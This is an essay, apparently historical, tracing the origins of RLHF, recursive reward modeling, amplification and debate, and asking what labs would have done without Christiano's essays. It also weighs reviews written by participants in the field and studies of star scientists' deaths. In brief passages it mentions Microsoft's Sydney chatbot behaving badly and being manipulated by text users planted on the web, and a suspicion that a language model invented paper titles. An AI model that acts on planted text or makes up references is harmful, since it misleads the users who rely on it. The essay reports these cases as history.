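| TAMER, from 2009 | A person scores individual actions, and the agent picks the action it expects to score best | Long-term planning by the agent; help for the person judging |
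| Preference-based reinforcement learning, from 2012 | An agent learns from a person's preferences between whole stretches of behaviour | Help for the person judging |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016 | An agent tries to maximise a reward that only the user knows | A practical way to compute the solution; a way to handle tasks the user can't evaluate |

With TAMER, a person who can't do a backflip can still teach one by rewarding the right movements. But the person has to work out which movements lead to a good result, and the agent is unlikely to find a clever solution its teacher hasn't thought of. A reward model lets the person judge the outcome and leaves the agent to find the actions that produce it.

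Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game between a user and an agent. Both start with the same probabilities for what the user's reward might be. The user then learns the actual reward, and both act to maximise it, so the user has a reason to act in ways that show the agent what it is. Leike and colleagues object that somebody still has to specify the starting probabilities, and that real users don't know their own reward functions. If they did, they could write them down. Leike and colleagues still credit the model with two insights that motivate their own plan: that an agent can pursue a reward it has to infer, and that finding efficient ways to communicate intentions is a central difficulty.

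TAMER and the first preference-based work came before Christiano's 2015 essays, so learning from human feedback can't have started with him. Berkeley is less clearly an outside source, because Christiano was a doctoral student there in 2016.

None of the three has an agent help a person evaluate the next agent, but others had already publicly described the need for something like it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described scalable oversight, which Leike and colleagues treat as a narrower version of their own problem. Christiano and Steinhardt were co-authors, so this source is not independent of the essayists. Taylor et al. (2016), at MIRI, asked how to train systems whose actions an intelligent overseer could assess more easily. Leike and colleagues list this among the problems closest to their approach.

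A team that already had reward models, and believed that judging work is usually easier than doing it, might well have thought of using one agent to help judge another. Leike and colleagues compare their scheme to a company in which managers evaluate their staff with help from other teams, a comparison they could have made without reading any alignment essays.

### Grades of independence

Grading each resemblance by how much contact was behind it is more useful than giving a yes-or-no answer, which would hide most of these differences.

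| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | The later group had no access to the earlier work | Henry Cavendish's discoveries, many of which other scientists made again before anyone knew of his |
| Separate | Access was possible, but nothing suggests that the later group used it | Iterated amplification and AlphaGo Zero |
| Partly independent | The later group knew something of the earlier idea but seem to have taken their own route | The recursive step in DeepMind's method |
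| Inseparable | Colleagues developed the ideas alongside each other | Debate and iterated amplification |
| Borrowed | The later authors acknowledge the source | DeepMind's analogy with complexity theory, from the debate paper |

Parts of the same method can get different grades. The reward models in DeepMind's plan continued work that three of its authors had done with Christiano, while the analogy with complexity theory was openly borrowed. The middle grade for the recursive step depends heavily on Leike's account of what his team thought amplification was. That grade would rise to "separate" if an early DeepMind draft described the recursion without mentioning amplification, and fall to "borrowed" if an early draft cited the post Dai linked to.

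## Using reviews written by people in the field they review

Few people will read 300 papers to find out where an idea came from. Most read a review and rely on it to learn which works were central and what led to what. If a popular review gets this wrong, dozens of later accounts may repeat the error and seem to confirm one another.

In 2018 the field was so small that anyone able to review it was probably working in it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) at the Australian National University. Six months later Everitt and five co-authors published DeepMind's research plan. Shah was even closer to his subject. He had collated the value learning series and was writing a newsletter on the field when he published *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) on the Alignment Forum. He joined DeepMind later that year. Anyone who relies on his review for a history of the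 forum and the labs is therefore relying partly on Shah's account of his own work.

### From the newsletter to the review

Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, summarising new papers and posts and adding his opinion of them. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), by that September it had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and a formal application process. In April 2019 it had 889 subscribers, far more than the number of researchers in the field. Shah considered the danger that researchers would all pick up a belief from the newsletter, then grow more confident when they found that everyone else held it too. He wasn't very worried, partly because he doubted that any single idea would stick with so many readers. Historians still have a problem, because two researchers who described the field the same way in 2020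 may both have learned it from Shah.

For the review, Shah chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300, most of which the newsletter had already covered. He favoured articles with some conceptual insight. He gave papers that mainly improved a score a brief link or left them out. He called these papers obviously important but thought there was little to say about them beyond the improvement. When research had both a blog post and a paper, he usually linked to the blog post.

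Both choices make essays more prominent than they would be in a lab's bibliography. DeepMind's 2018 agenda, by contrast, tends to cite formal papers for arguments that had also appeared in posts. Someone comparing the two might conclude that Shah and DeepMind had learned from different sources, even though they were often describing the same work.

Older work can also look new in Shah's review, because Shah gave the year after links from before 2018 but not after links to articles reposted in one of the forum's series. Christiano's 2015 essay on goal inference was reposted this way, so it would appear without a year.

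Shah treated the articles as a network, linked the closely related ones, and then ordered them to highlight the connections most salient to him. He warned readers that this order wasn't a ranking by importance. It isn't chronological either, so a topic may have developed before the one that precedes it in the review, or independently of it.

### The people behind one passage

Shah left authors and organisations out of the text. He suggested that readers use this as a chance to judge which arguments mattered by the ideas, not by their trust in whoever wrote them. That is a good reason in a field where a post by Christiano might persuade people partly because he wrote it. But the omission makes the review hard to use for attribution, because readers can't see when several ideas come from the same few people.

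This matters a great deal in the passage on scaling to superhuman abilities and the part on universality that follows it. The main ideas there came from these people:

| Idea | People behind it | Christiano's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Christiano, with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei on the 2018 paper | Originator |
| Recursive reward modeling | Leike, Krueger and colleagues | Commented on the agenda before publication |
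| Debate | Irving, Christiano and Amodei | Co-author |
| Factored cognition, the hypothesis that many people each doing a small part could perform any task | Andreas Stuhlmüller and the non-profit Ought | Amplification depends on it |
| Ascription universality, meaning that an overseer knows whatever the system it oversees knows | Christiano | Originator |
| Quantilization, or choosing at random from the best fraction of possible actions | Jessica Taylor of MIRI | None apparent |

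Christiano originated two of the six ideas, co-wrote the paper on a third and had some connection with two more. Without the names, a reader could think the ideas came from six different groups.

Shah also writes that amplification and debate would probably either both work or both fail, because both try to reach the answer that an enormous tree of people would reach. But Christiano had told Leike much the same thing in November 2018, describing it as a view he shared with Irving. The claim may therefore have started as the opinion of two people with a stake in both methods, even though it reads like the field's judgement.

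Shah also leaves out his own name. In a passage on goal-directed systems, he writes that a challenge to the usual argument about utility functions prompted a series of articles on other versions of that argument. The challenge is essentially the one he made in part two of the value learning series. He is claiming that his own essay influenced other writers, but a reader who doesn't recognise it will think the judgment comes from a neutral reviewer. The claim may well be right, and a reader could test it by checking whether the later articles cite the essay and what they say about it.

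Readers can recover the names. Shah listed the references in a separate document, and the newsletter credited authors. One issue, for example, gives Scott Garrabrant's name right after the title of his post and labels Shah's comment "Rohin's opinion". Other surveys also supply names. Shah's review explains intent alignment without saying whose idea it was, but Carroll credits Christiano with a definition in almost the same words.

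### Sorting by institution or by agenda

An annual review for charitable donors, which Shah's post links to, had covered much of the same research in December 2018. Its author wanted to compare each organisation's output with its budget, so the review sorted the work by institution and gave authors' names for most papers. It included studies of asteroids and nuclear war because some of the institutions also worked on those subjects.

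This arrangement makes it easy to see what OpenAI and DeepMind published, but it obscures work by people from several organizations. The review lists the value learning series under CHAI and notes that researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute also contributed. It doesn't mention that Christiano, by then at OpenAI, contributed too. The reviewer thought most of the series so far wasn't very new, which is unsurprising since many of the early essays were reprints.

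The donors' reviewer also made stronger claims than Shah about where ideas came from. The reviewer called debate an extension of Christiano's project, and thought the safety team's decision to work on DeepMind's agenda was bigger news than the ideas in it. Shah says only that one can describe DeepMind's method as an instance of amplification, and that debate isn't one. This leaves the ideas' origins open, which fits better with what Leike and Christiano had said publicly about those origins.

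A review can leave out an organisation for unexpected reasons. After the donors' review came out, one organisation asked the author to remove its section, and the author reluctantly did. A historian who didn't know this might conclude that the organisation had done nothing worth reviewing.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) is a more recent attempt, by people who say they specialize in almost none of the work it covers. They spent about two hours on each entry. They collected more than 2,000 links from a year of papers, posts and tweets, and kept about 700. They list the big labs first and then sort the research by agenda. An agenda can be work with similar methods, similar aims or just the same leaders and collaborators.

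Many entries include a list headed "Some names". Shah is listed under Google DeepMind, monitoring models' written reasoning, and testing models for scheming, which shows that he is involved in several lines of work. The project's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also lists who wrote individual papers. But the names show who was working on a topic in 2025 and where they worked then. Leike, for instance, is under Anthropic, though he did his early work on reward models at DeepMind.

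Arb Research isn't completely separate from the people it reviews. Its reviewers thank Owain Evans and Victoria Krakovna, among many others, for help, and Shah had also thanked Krakovna in 2020. They list their own funder, Coefficient Giving, as a funder of some of the agendas. A 2023 review of live agendas, apparently the first in the same annual series, links to Shah's review. If Arb's review and Shah's group ideas in the same way, Arb's reviewers may have learned the grouping from Shah.

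A review's categories can suggest how a method developed. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, puts RLHF under value learning, beside inverse reinforcement learning, and makes scalable oversight a separate category. Arb Research puts the work of the labs' post-training teams, who use methods such as RLHF, under "iterative alignment". A reader might assume from the first scheme alone that RLHF grew out of the value learning essays, or miss any connection if they saw only the second. Both are reasonable ways to sort current research, but neither is evidence of where RLHF came from. The CHAI researcher admits that the taxonomy is probably biased towards familiar areas.

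### How far to trust a participant

A review is better evidence that a piece of work existed than of what caused it, because a reader can usually confirm that the work exists by following a link. The links are worth following because reviews can contain errors. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups in the 2025 review, reported that three of the studio's listed outputs had correct links but apparently invented titles. The commenter also reported that a listed critique of the studio's work had a placeholder link and didn't seem to exist, and suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique.

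Causes are harder to check, and the reviewer may have to rely on what other people say about them. Shah tried to describe each article in a way its authors would agree with. He thanked four DeepMind researchers (Leike, Krakovna, Everitt and Jonathan Uesato), as well as Habryka and Ben Pace from the team that ran the forum. Their help probably made his descriptions of the methods more accurate, but it would not have corrected a mistake the authors had made about how original their work was.

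A participant may also tell the field's story to suit an argument. In April 2020, Shah discussed his review with Shlegeris on the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. Shah began with the traditional argument that powerful AI systems would maximise utility. Shlegeris made what he called a minor complaint, that Shah was setting the argument up to knock it down and so unfairly making the early case for AI safety sound wrong.

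Shah replied that people probably had good private reasons for thinking AI was risky, but that some of what they wrote down was not very good. He wrote a post against the flawed argument mainly because he had believed it himself for half a year. Shlegeris agreed that he had been wrong to find it persuasive. If they are right about the gap between private beliefs and published arguments, anyone who writes a history from publications alone will misjudge what people in the field thought.

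Shah sent out the short version of the review as an issue of the newsletter, went through the review on the podcast, and based much of a talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, on it. In the talk he supplies a few of the missing names, listing CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Ought among the organisations working on how to specify what people want. The review, newsletter, podcast and talk all give Shah's account, so together they count as only one source. Shlegeris is a second source on the points he disputed, though he was also a participant, having co-written the amplification paper.

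The best check on a recollection is a document from the time. The newsletter's early issues show what Shah thought in 2018 better than the 2020 review does, because he wrote them before he could know which ideas would matter. If a later history treats an essay as a turning point but it got only one line in the newsletter, either Shah missed its importance or it became important afterwards. Christiano's 2023 recollections of RLHF at OpenAI need the same check, however honest he was trying to be.

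Insiders, however, know about conversations, drafts and abandoned plans that outsiders never see. In the case of debate, the donors' reviewer could tell from the published papers that it resembled Christiano's other proposals, but only someone who had been at OpenAI could report that Irving arrived already wanting to use debate to go beyond RLHF. If historians threw out Christiano's testimony because he had an interest in the matter, they would be left with the outsider's guess.

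Being an insider at one organisation doesn't make someone an insider at another. In January 2020 Shah knew CHAI from working there, and knew OpenAI and DeepMind from their publications and from talking to their staff. On why DeepMind chose reward models, Leike would be a better source than Shah, and a draft of the agenda from the summer of 2018 would be better than either. Leike's memory could still help a historian find that draft. If he recalled a meeting that changed the plan, the historian would at least know which month's notes and emails to ask for.

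## Estimating what labs would have done without the essays or their authors

If the essays shaped lab research, the labs would have done something different without them. Testing that claim means imagining that Christiano, Shah and the others took the same lab jobs but never published their essays. People often imagine instead that they published the essays but never joined a lab, and treat the result as an answer about the essays.

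An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose these are the years in which OpenAI would have first trained a language model with RLHF:

| | Christiano joins OpenAI | Christiano never joins |
|---|---|---|
| Essays published | 2019 | 2021 |
| Essays not published | 2019 | 2022 |

Only the top-left entry is real history. With the essays public, Christiano's arrival brings the work forward by two years. Once he has arrived, publishing the essays changes nothing, because he can explain the idea to his colleagues. A historian could therefore prove that his arrival made a two-year difference and still not know whether the essays mattered. If he had stayed away, the essays would have made a difference of a year, since someone at OpenAI might have learned the idea by reading them.

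Hiring complicates this estimate. If OpenAI recruited Christiano partly because of his posts, it might not have hired him without them, and some of the effect of his joining should be credited to the essays. The example leaves out this effect because it assumes he would have had the job anyway. Estimating the essays' influence through hiring requires asking what would have happened if they had not been published and the lab had been free to hire someone else.

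Christiano told TIME that the work on RLHF at OpenAI had two sources, his own long effort to work out what a plausible solution to alignment would look like and a community of researchers, especially in robotics, who studied how to learn reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify. Nothing in this account depends on a colleague having read a post. He would have brought his thinking to OpenAI even if he had never published it, and the robotics research existed without him.

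### The disagreement between Christiano and Habryka

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against critics who thought it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He argued partly that other people would have done the work anyway. He thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, and that someone was more and more certain to develop it as it came to matter more. He later added what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

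Habryka, who had announced the Alignment Forum in 2018, disagreed. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that it explained most of ChatGPT's success. He argued that if RLHF had been inevitable, other capabilities-focused labs should have had it by then. As far as he knew, none did except Anthropic, which he set aside because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also recalled people arguing, before ChatGPT, that their work on RLHF was valuable because it might well not happen without them.

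Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to come sooner or later. He said that doing it early let researchers start sooner on later problems and steered people towards a clean method in which developers can change the reward. When another critic said that the work must have made no difference, Christiano answered that the main effect of most science and engineering is to bring things forward. His position is consistent, since a person can advance a method by three years even if others would eventually have developed it. But it is harder to test, because a historian has to estimate when somebody else would have done the work.

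Christiano cited John Schulman as someone he thought would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano believed that Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Schulman's earlier research gives this argument some support, because he already had one of RLHF's main components. He was the first author of a 2017 paper on proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives as its example of how to train a model against a learned reward.

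Habryka found the example unimpressive because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would give more weight to RLHF teams at organisations where Christiano had not been involved and his opinions had not swayed the staff.

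Habryka was right to ask for this, and not only because of Schulman's motives. Schulman's team worked at a company where Irving and Christiano had already built the infrastructure for RLHF on language models and published results with it, so what the team did is poor evidence of what it would have done without that head start.

But the other labs' delay is also weaker evidence than Habryka suggested. If Christiano was right that companies would adopt RLHF once it mattered commercially, most of them would not yet have had it in 2022. The same delay would be expected if Habryka was right, so it does little to show which of them was right.

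They also disagreed about what would have replaced RLHF. Christiano thought OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on examples of good dialogue, with very similar effects. Habryka thought this would have been much harder to control, and in February 2023 he pointed to what seemed to be a test. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was behaving badly, and another commenter had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since Google's LaMDA, an earlier chatbot without RLHF, didn't repeat itself the way Sydney did. Sydney could also search the web, where users planted text to manipulate it. The case couldn't settle the argument because Sydney was a single chatbot that differed in so many ways, and people could only guess how it had been trained.

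Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work to RLHF hadn't gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and methods of breaking up questions to give interesting results on much smaller models, and said he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suited small models. If so, having RLHF early helped alignment less than he had hoped.

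Habryka and Christiano disagreed partly about what they were measuring. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to investment in AI, which Christiano called unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he meant $10 billion out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, an effect of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he would probably agree. They still disagreed about timing. Christiano guessed that OpenAI would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks if it had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are about the release of ChatGPT, so neither measures the effect of RLHF alone.

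Christiano had also objected that if every event got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the credit would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He later noticed a flaw in this argument. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and each variance is the square of a cause's typical effect. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². By the same reasoning, showing that Christiano made a large difference would not reduce how much difference Schulman or the essays could have made.

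### Groups outside Christiano's circle

Applying Habryka's test means finding groups that shared no staff with Christiano's teams, establishing when they did their work, and checking whether they had read the published papers. The best candidate for independent invention comes from research on summarising news.

Researchers in that field had been using reinforcement learning to raise a system's score on ROUGE, a measure of how many word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University in Israel found that ROUGE scores barely distinguished good summaries of an article from mediocre ones. They trained a model on existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles to predict which of two summaries people would rate higher. Its scores correlated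 with human judgement at about 0.5, compared with less than 0.3 for ROUGE.

They then trained two summarising systems with the model's scores as the reward. In one test, three people rated summaries of 20 articles. The version trained on the model's scores got the higher rating for 75 per cent of the articles, and the version trained on ROUGE for 15 per cent.

Böhm and colleagues posted a method with the main parts of RLHF on 3 September 2019, shortly before OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models. They don't cite the 2017 RLHF paper. For learning from ratings and preferences, they cite research on machine translation and summarising. Christiano and Leike's team had used the same formula for the probability that one option beats another, but statisticians had used it for paired comparisons since the 1950s, so the shared formula is not a sign of borrowing.

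They might have heard of the 2017 paper, which was two years old by then, but they arrived at the method through a problem in their own field and suggested extending it to translation and dialogue. So some form of RLHF for language would very likely have appeared without Christiano. This is weaker evidence about when a company would have used RLHF to build a general assistant. In their more ambitious system, the learned reward affected only which sentences the system selected, and a separately trained component rephrased them.

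Other outsiders came close in 2017. Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé and Jordan Boyd-Graber used reinforcement learning to train a translation system on simulated human feedback, much like the synthetic version Christiano had considered. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) cites this work.

Some outsiders knew about the 2017 paper and chose a different method. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), by Jaques, Ghandeharioun and their MIT colleagues, cites it as an example of asking people to press a button, which the MIT group thought would not scale. The group let people chat online with more than 40 dialogue models and afterwards calculated rewards from the users' reactions, such as positive sentiment, longer conversations and how often they typed "ha". Users could also vote on individual replies, but few did. People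 who chatted with the bots gave the one trained on votes a total rating of 13.0 and the one trained on sentiment 15.4, although the margins of error overlap.

The MIT study suggests that without OpenAI's work, the field might have tried harder to learn from people's reactions. If we ask only when someone else would have done RLHF, we overlook the possibility that they would have preferred a different method. The MIT researchers also penalised their models for straying too far from the language they had first learned. A similar penalty became standard in RLHF, so outsiders were already working with another of its parts.

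Later groups are easier to find, but most of them had OpenAI's papers to follow. *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (2022) used human feedback to train a system that summarises conversations. It lists OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers as inspirations, along with work by Böhm and colleagues, an apparently independent group. By 2023 a newcomer could learn RLHF from *A Survey of Large Language Models*, a textbook-style account that explains it largely through InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT.

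Counting citations would exaggerate how much some of these papers owe to OpenAI. For example, *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on simpler algorithms for RLHF, lists OpenAI's summarisation paper twice in its references, once under 2020 and once under 2022.

Meta is a better answer to Habryka than Anthropic is, since it didn't grow out of OpenAI. *Llama 2* (July 2023) describes Meta's use of RLHF, but it came out after OpenAI had published the method and ChatGPT had attracted an enormous number of users. Meta's adoption shows that a company without Christiano could use RLHF once others had shown that it worked, but not that Meta would have developed it unprompted. DeepMind presented an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022, before ChatGPT, but Irving was one of its senior researchers, so Habryka's test would exclude it.

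The evidence is thinner for scalable oversight. The 2026 study of debate, which the Australian government supported, cites Irving, so at best it shows that researchers adopted debate after it was published. It would count as outside adoption only if its researchers had no working ties to Irving, and even then it would not be evidence that anyone else would have invented debate.

### Where the work went when people left

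Between 2019 and 2024, Irving, Christiano and Leike left OpenAI or DeepMind a total of five times. If a lab's work depended on one of them, it should have slowed when he left or moved with him.

OpenAI continued to work on RLHF after Irving left in 2019, though he also worked on it at DeepMind. He took his theoretical research on debate with him, first to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute, where it continued into 2026. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, published the year after he left, still includes debate among its methods of scalable oversight, so by then the idea evidently had supporters there who could carry on without him.

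RLHF also continued at OpenAI after Christiano left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on theory and testing models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI no longer needed him for RLHF in 2021, but it may have needed him in 2017.

The timing of Christiano's departure from OpenAI was not random either. He told TIME that he mainly wanted to return to theory, but also that he had less reason to stay because several of his collaborators were leaving to found Anthropic at about the same time. If OpenAI's alignment research had changed that year, nobody could have said how much of the change was due to losing Christiano rather than the others.

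Leike's moves are just as hard to interpret. DeepMind continued its work on human feedback after he went to OpenAI in 2021. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024 and was still there in 2025. Within days of his resignation, OpenAI disbanded the long-term safety team he had co-led. This could mean that the team depended on him, but the company priorities he resigned over could also have led OpenAI to disband it.

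The five departures can help estimate what the labs would have done without the authors, but not what they would have done without the essays, which stayed online where anyone at either lab could still read them.

### The deaths of star scientists

Economists have studied what happens to research after a leading scientist dies. They use deaths rather than job changes because scientists usually don't choose when they die.

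Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active. They excluded another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The 112 had an average of 47 co-authors each, which gave 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author. For comparison, they matched each co-author with a similar scientist whose own star co-author was still alive.

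They then used difference in differences. If, for example, the dead stars' collaborators went from ten papers to eight while the comparison group went from ten to nine, the estimated effect of the death would be a loss of one paper, because the other would probably have been lost anyway. On average, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. It fell more among those who worked on topics close to the star's. The economists found no larger drop among collaborators of stars who were well connected to funding bodies, so they think collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas.

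A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined the deaths of 452 star scientists and measured whole areas of research. The researchers divided each star's recent work into narrow subfields, using a program that groups articles by their words and keywords and ignores who cited or worked with whom. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 comparison subfields whose stars were alive.

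After a star died, articles by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years the newcomers had made up the whole loss. Most of them had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on other literature, and their additional articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Hardly any of the stars had sat on funding panels or edited journals just before they died. The economists suspect that outsiders were simply reluctant to challenge a dominant figure.

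The result counts against both simple answers about Christiano. If he had never gone to OpenAI, his collaborators would probably have done less of this work, but people outside his circle might have done more, perhaps in a different way. Jaques and colleagues, for example, were already trying another approach. A historian who removes Christiano's papers from the record and assumes everyone else's would have stayed the same will overestimate the loss.

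The economists warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently. Life scientists tend to cluster in small, nearly independent subfields, whereas large-scale AI research is concentrated in a few companies with huge computing budgets.

*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) is closer to the labs' case because it studies scientists who moved. It followed 9,483 leading life scientists, of whom 2,894 moved to an institution at least 50 miles away, and compared citations of the movers' earlier articles and patents with citations of similar work by scientists who stayed. After a move, researchers near the old institution kept citing the mover's articles almost as often as before, while those near the new one cited them much more. But inventors near the old institution cited the articles less in their patents, and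 their citations of the mover's patents fell even more.

If AI labs behave similarly, OpenAI's papers could keep citing an idea after its author left, even as the company's engineers used it less. A reader who checked only the bibliographies would miss the decline.

Five departures are too few to reproduce studies like these, even with perfect records. Suppose chance alone typically moves a research area's output by 50 per cent over the relevant years. The average over n independent departures then has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, or about 2.4 points for 452 deaths and 22 for five departures. A fall of 20.7 per cent would be clear across 452 deaths but couldn't be distinguished from chance with only five departures.

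Studying more departures would reduce the role of chance, but it wouldn't solve the other problems. Irving, Christiano and Leike chose when to leave, and two of them left amid upheavals that also affected their colleagues. There are no matched labs that kept their equivalent researchers. And a person who changes jobs, unlike one who dies, can still talk to his old team.

### Records that would narrow the estimates

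The most useful documents for estimating what a lab would have done without a particular author would be its plans from before that person arrived. If OpenAI's research plans for 2017 already included learning from human feedback before Christiano accepted a job there, his joining made less difference than his own account suggests. If OpenAI's hiring files name the candidate it would have hired instead, that person's research proposal is probably the best available guide to what the lab would have done without Christiano.

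Estimating the effect of the essays requires different evidence, because Christiano also worked at OpenAI, which makes any effect of his writing hard to isolate. It would help to find a memo in which someone who had never worked with him linked to one of his posts and changed an experiment because of it. Successive drafts could confirm that the change came after the link. Interview notes might show whether a recruiter had read the essays and whether they affected the decision to hire him.

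Meta's internal messages could help with Habryka's test. If its researchers had decided before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 to build an RLHF system, ChatGPT's success can't have been the reason. They might still have been following OpenAI's papers, so a historian would also need to see what they cited in the proposal.

Interviews are the easiest evidence to get, but they are also the easiest to spoil with a leading question. Someone asked "Did Christiano's essay influence you?" already knows which answer would please the interviewer. It would be better to ask Schulman what he planned to work on after GPT-3, and to bring up RLHF only if he mentions it first. An even simpler question could work for Yang Gao, who worked on the Darmstadt summaries: had anyone on the team read the 2017 paper before they began?
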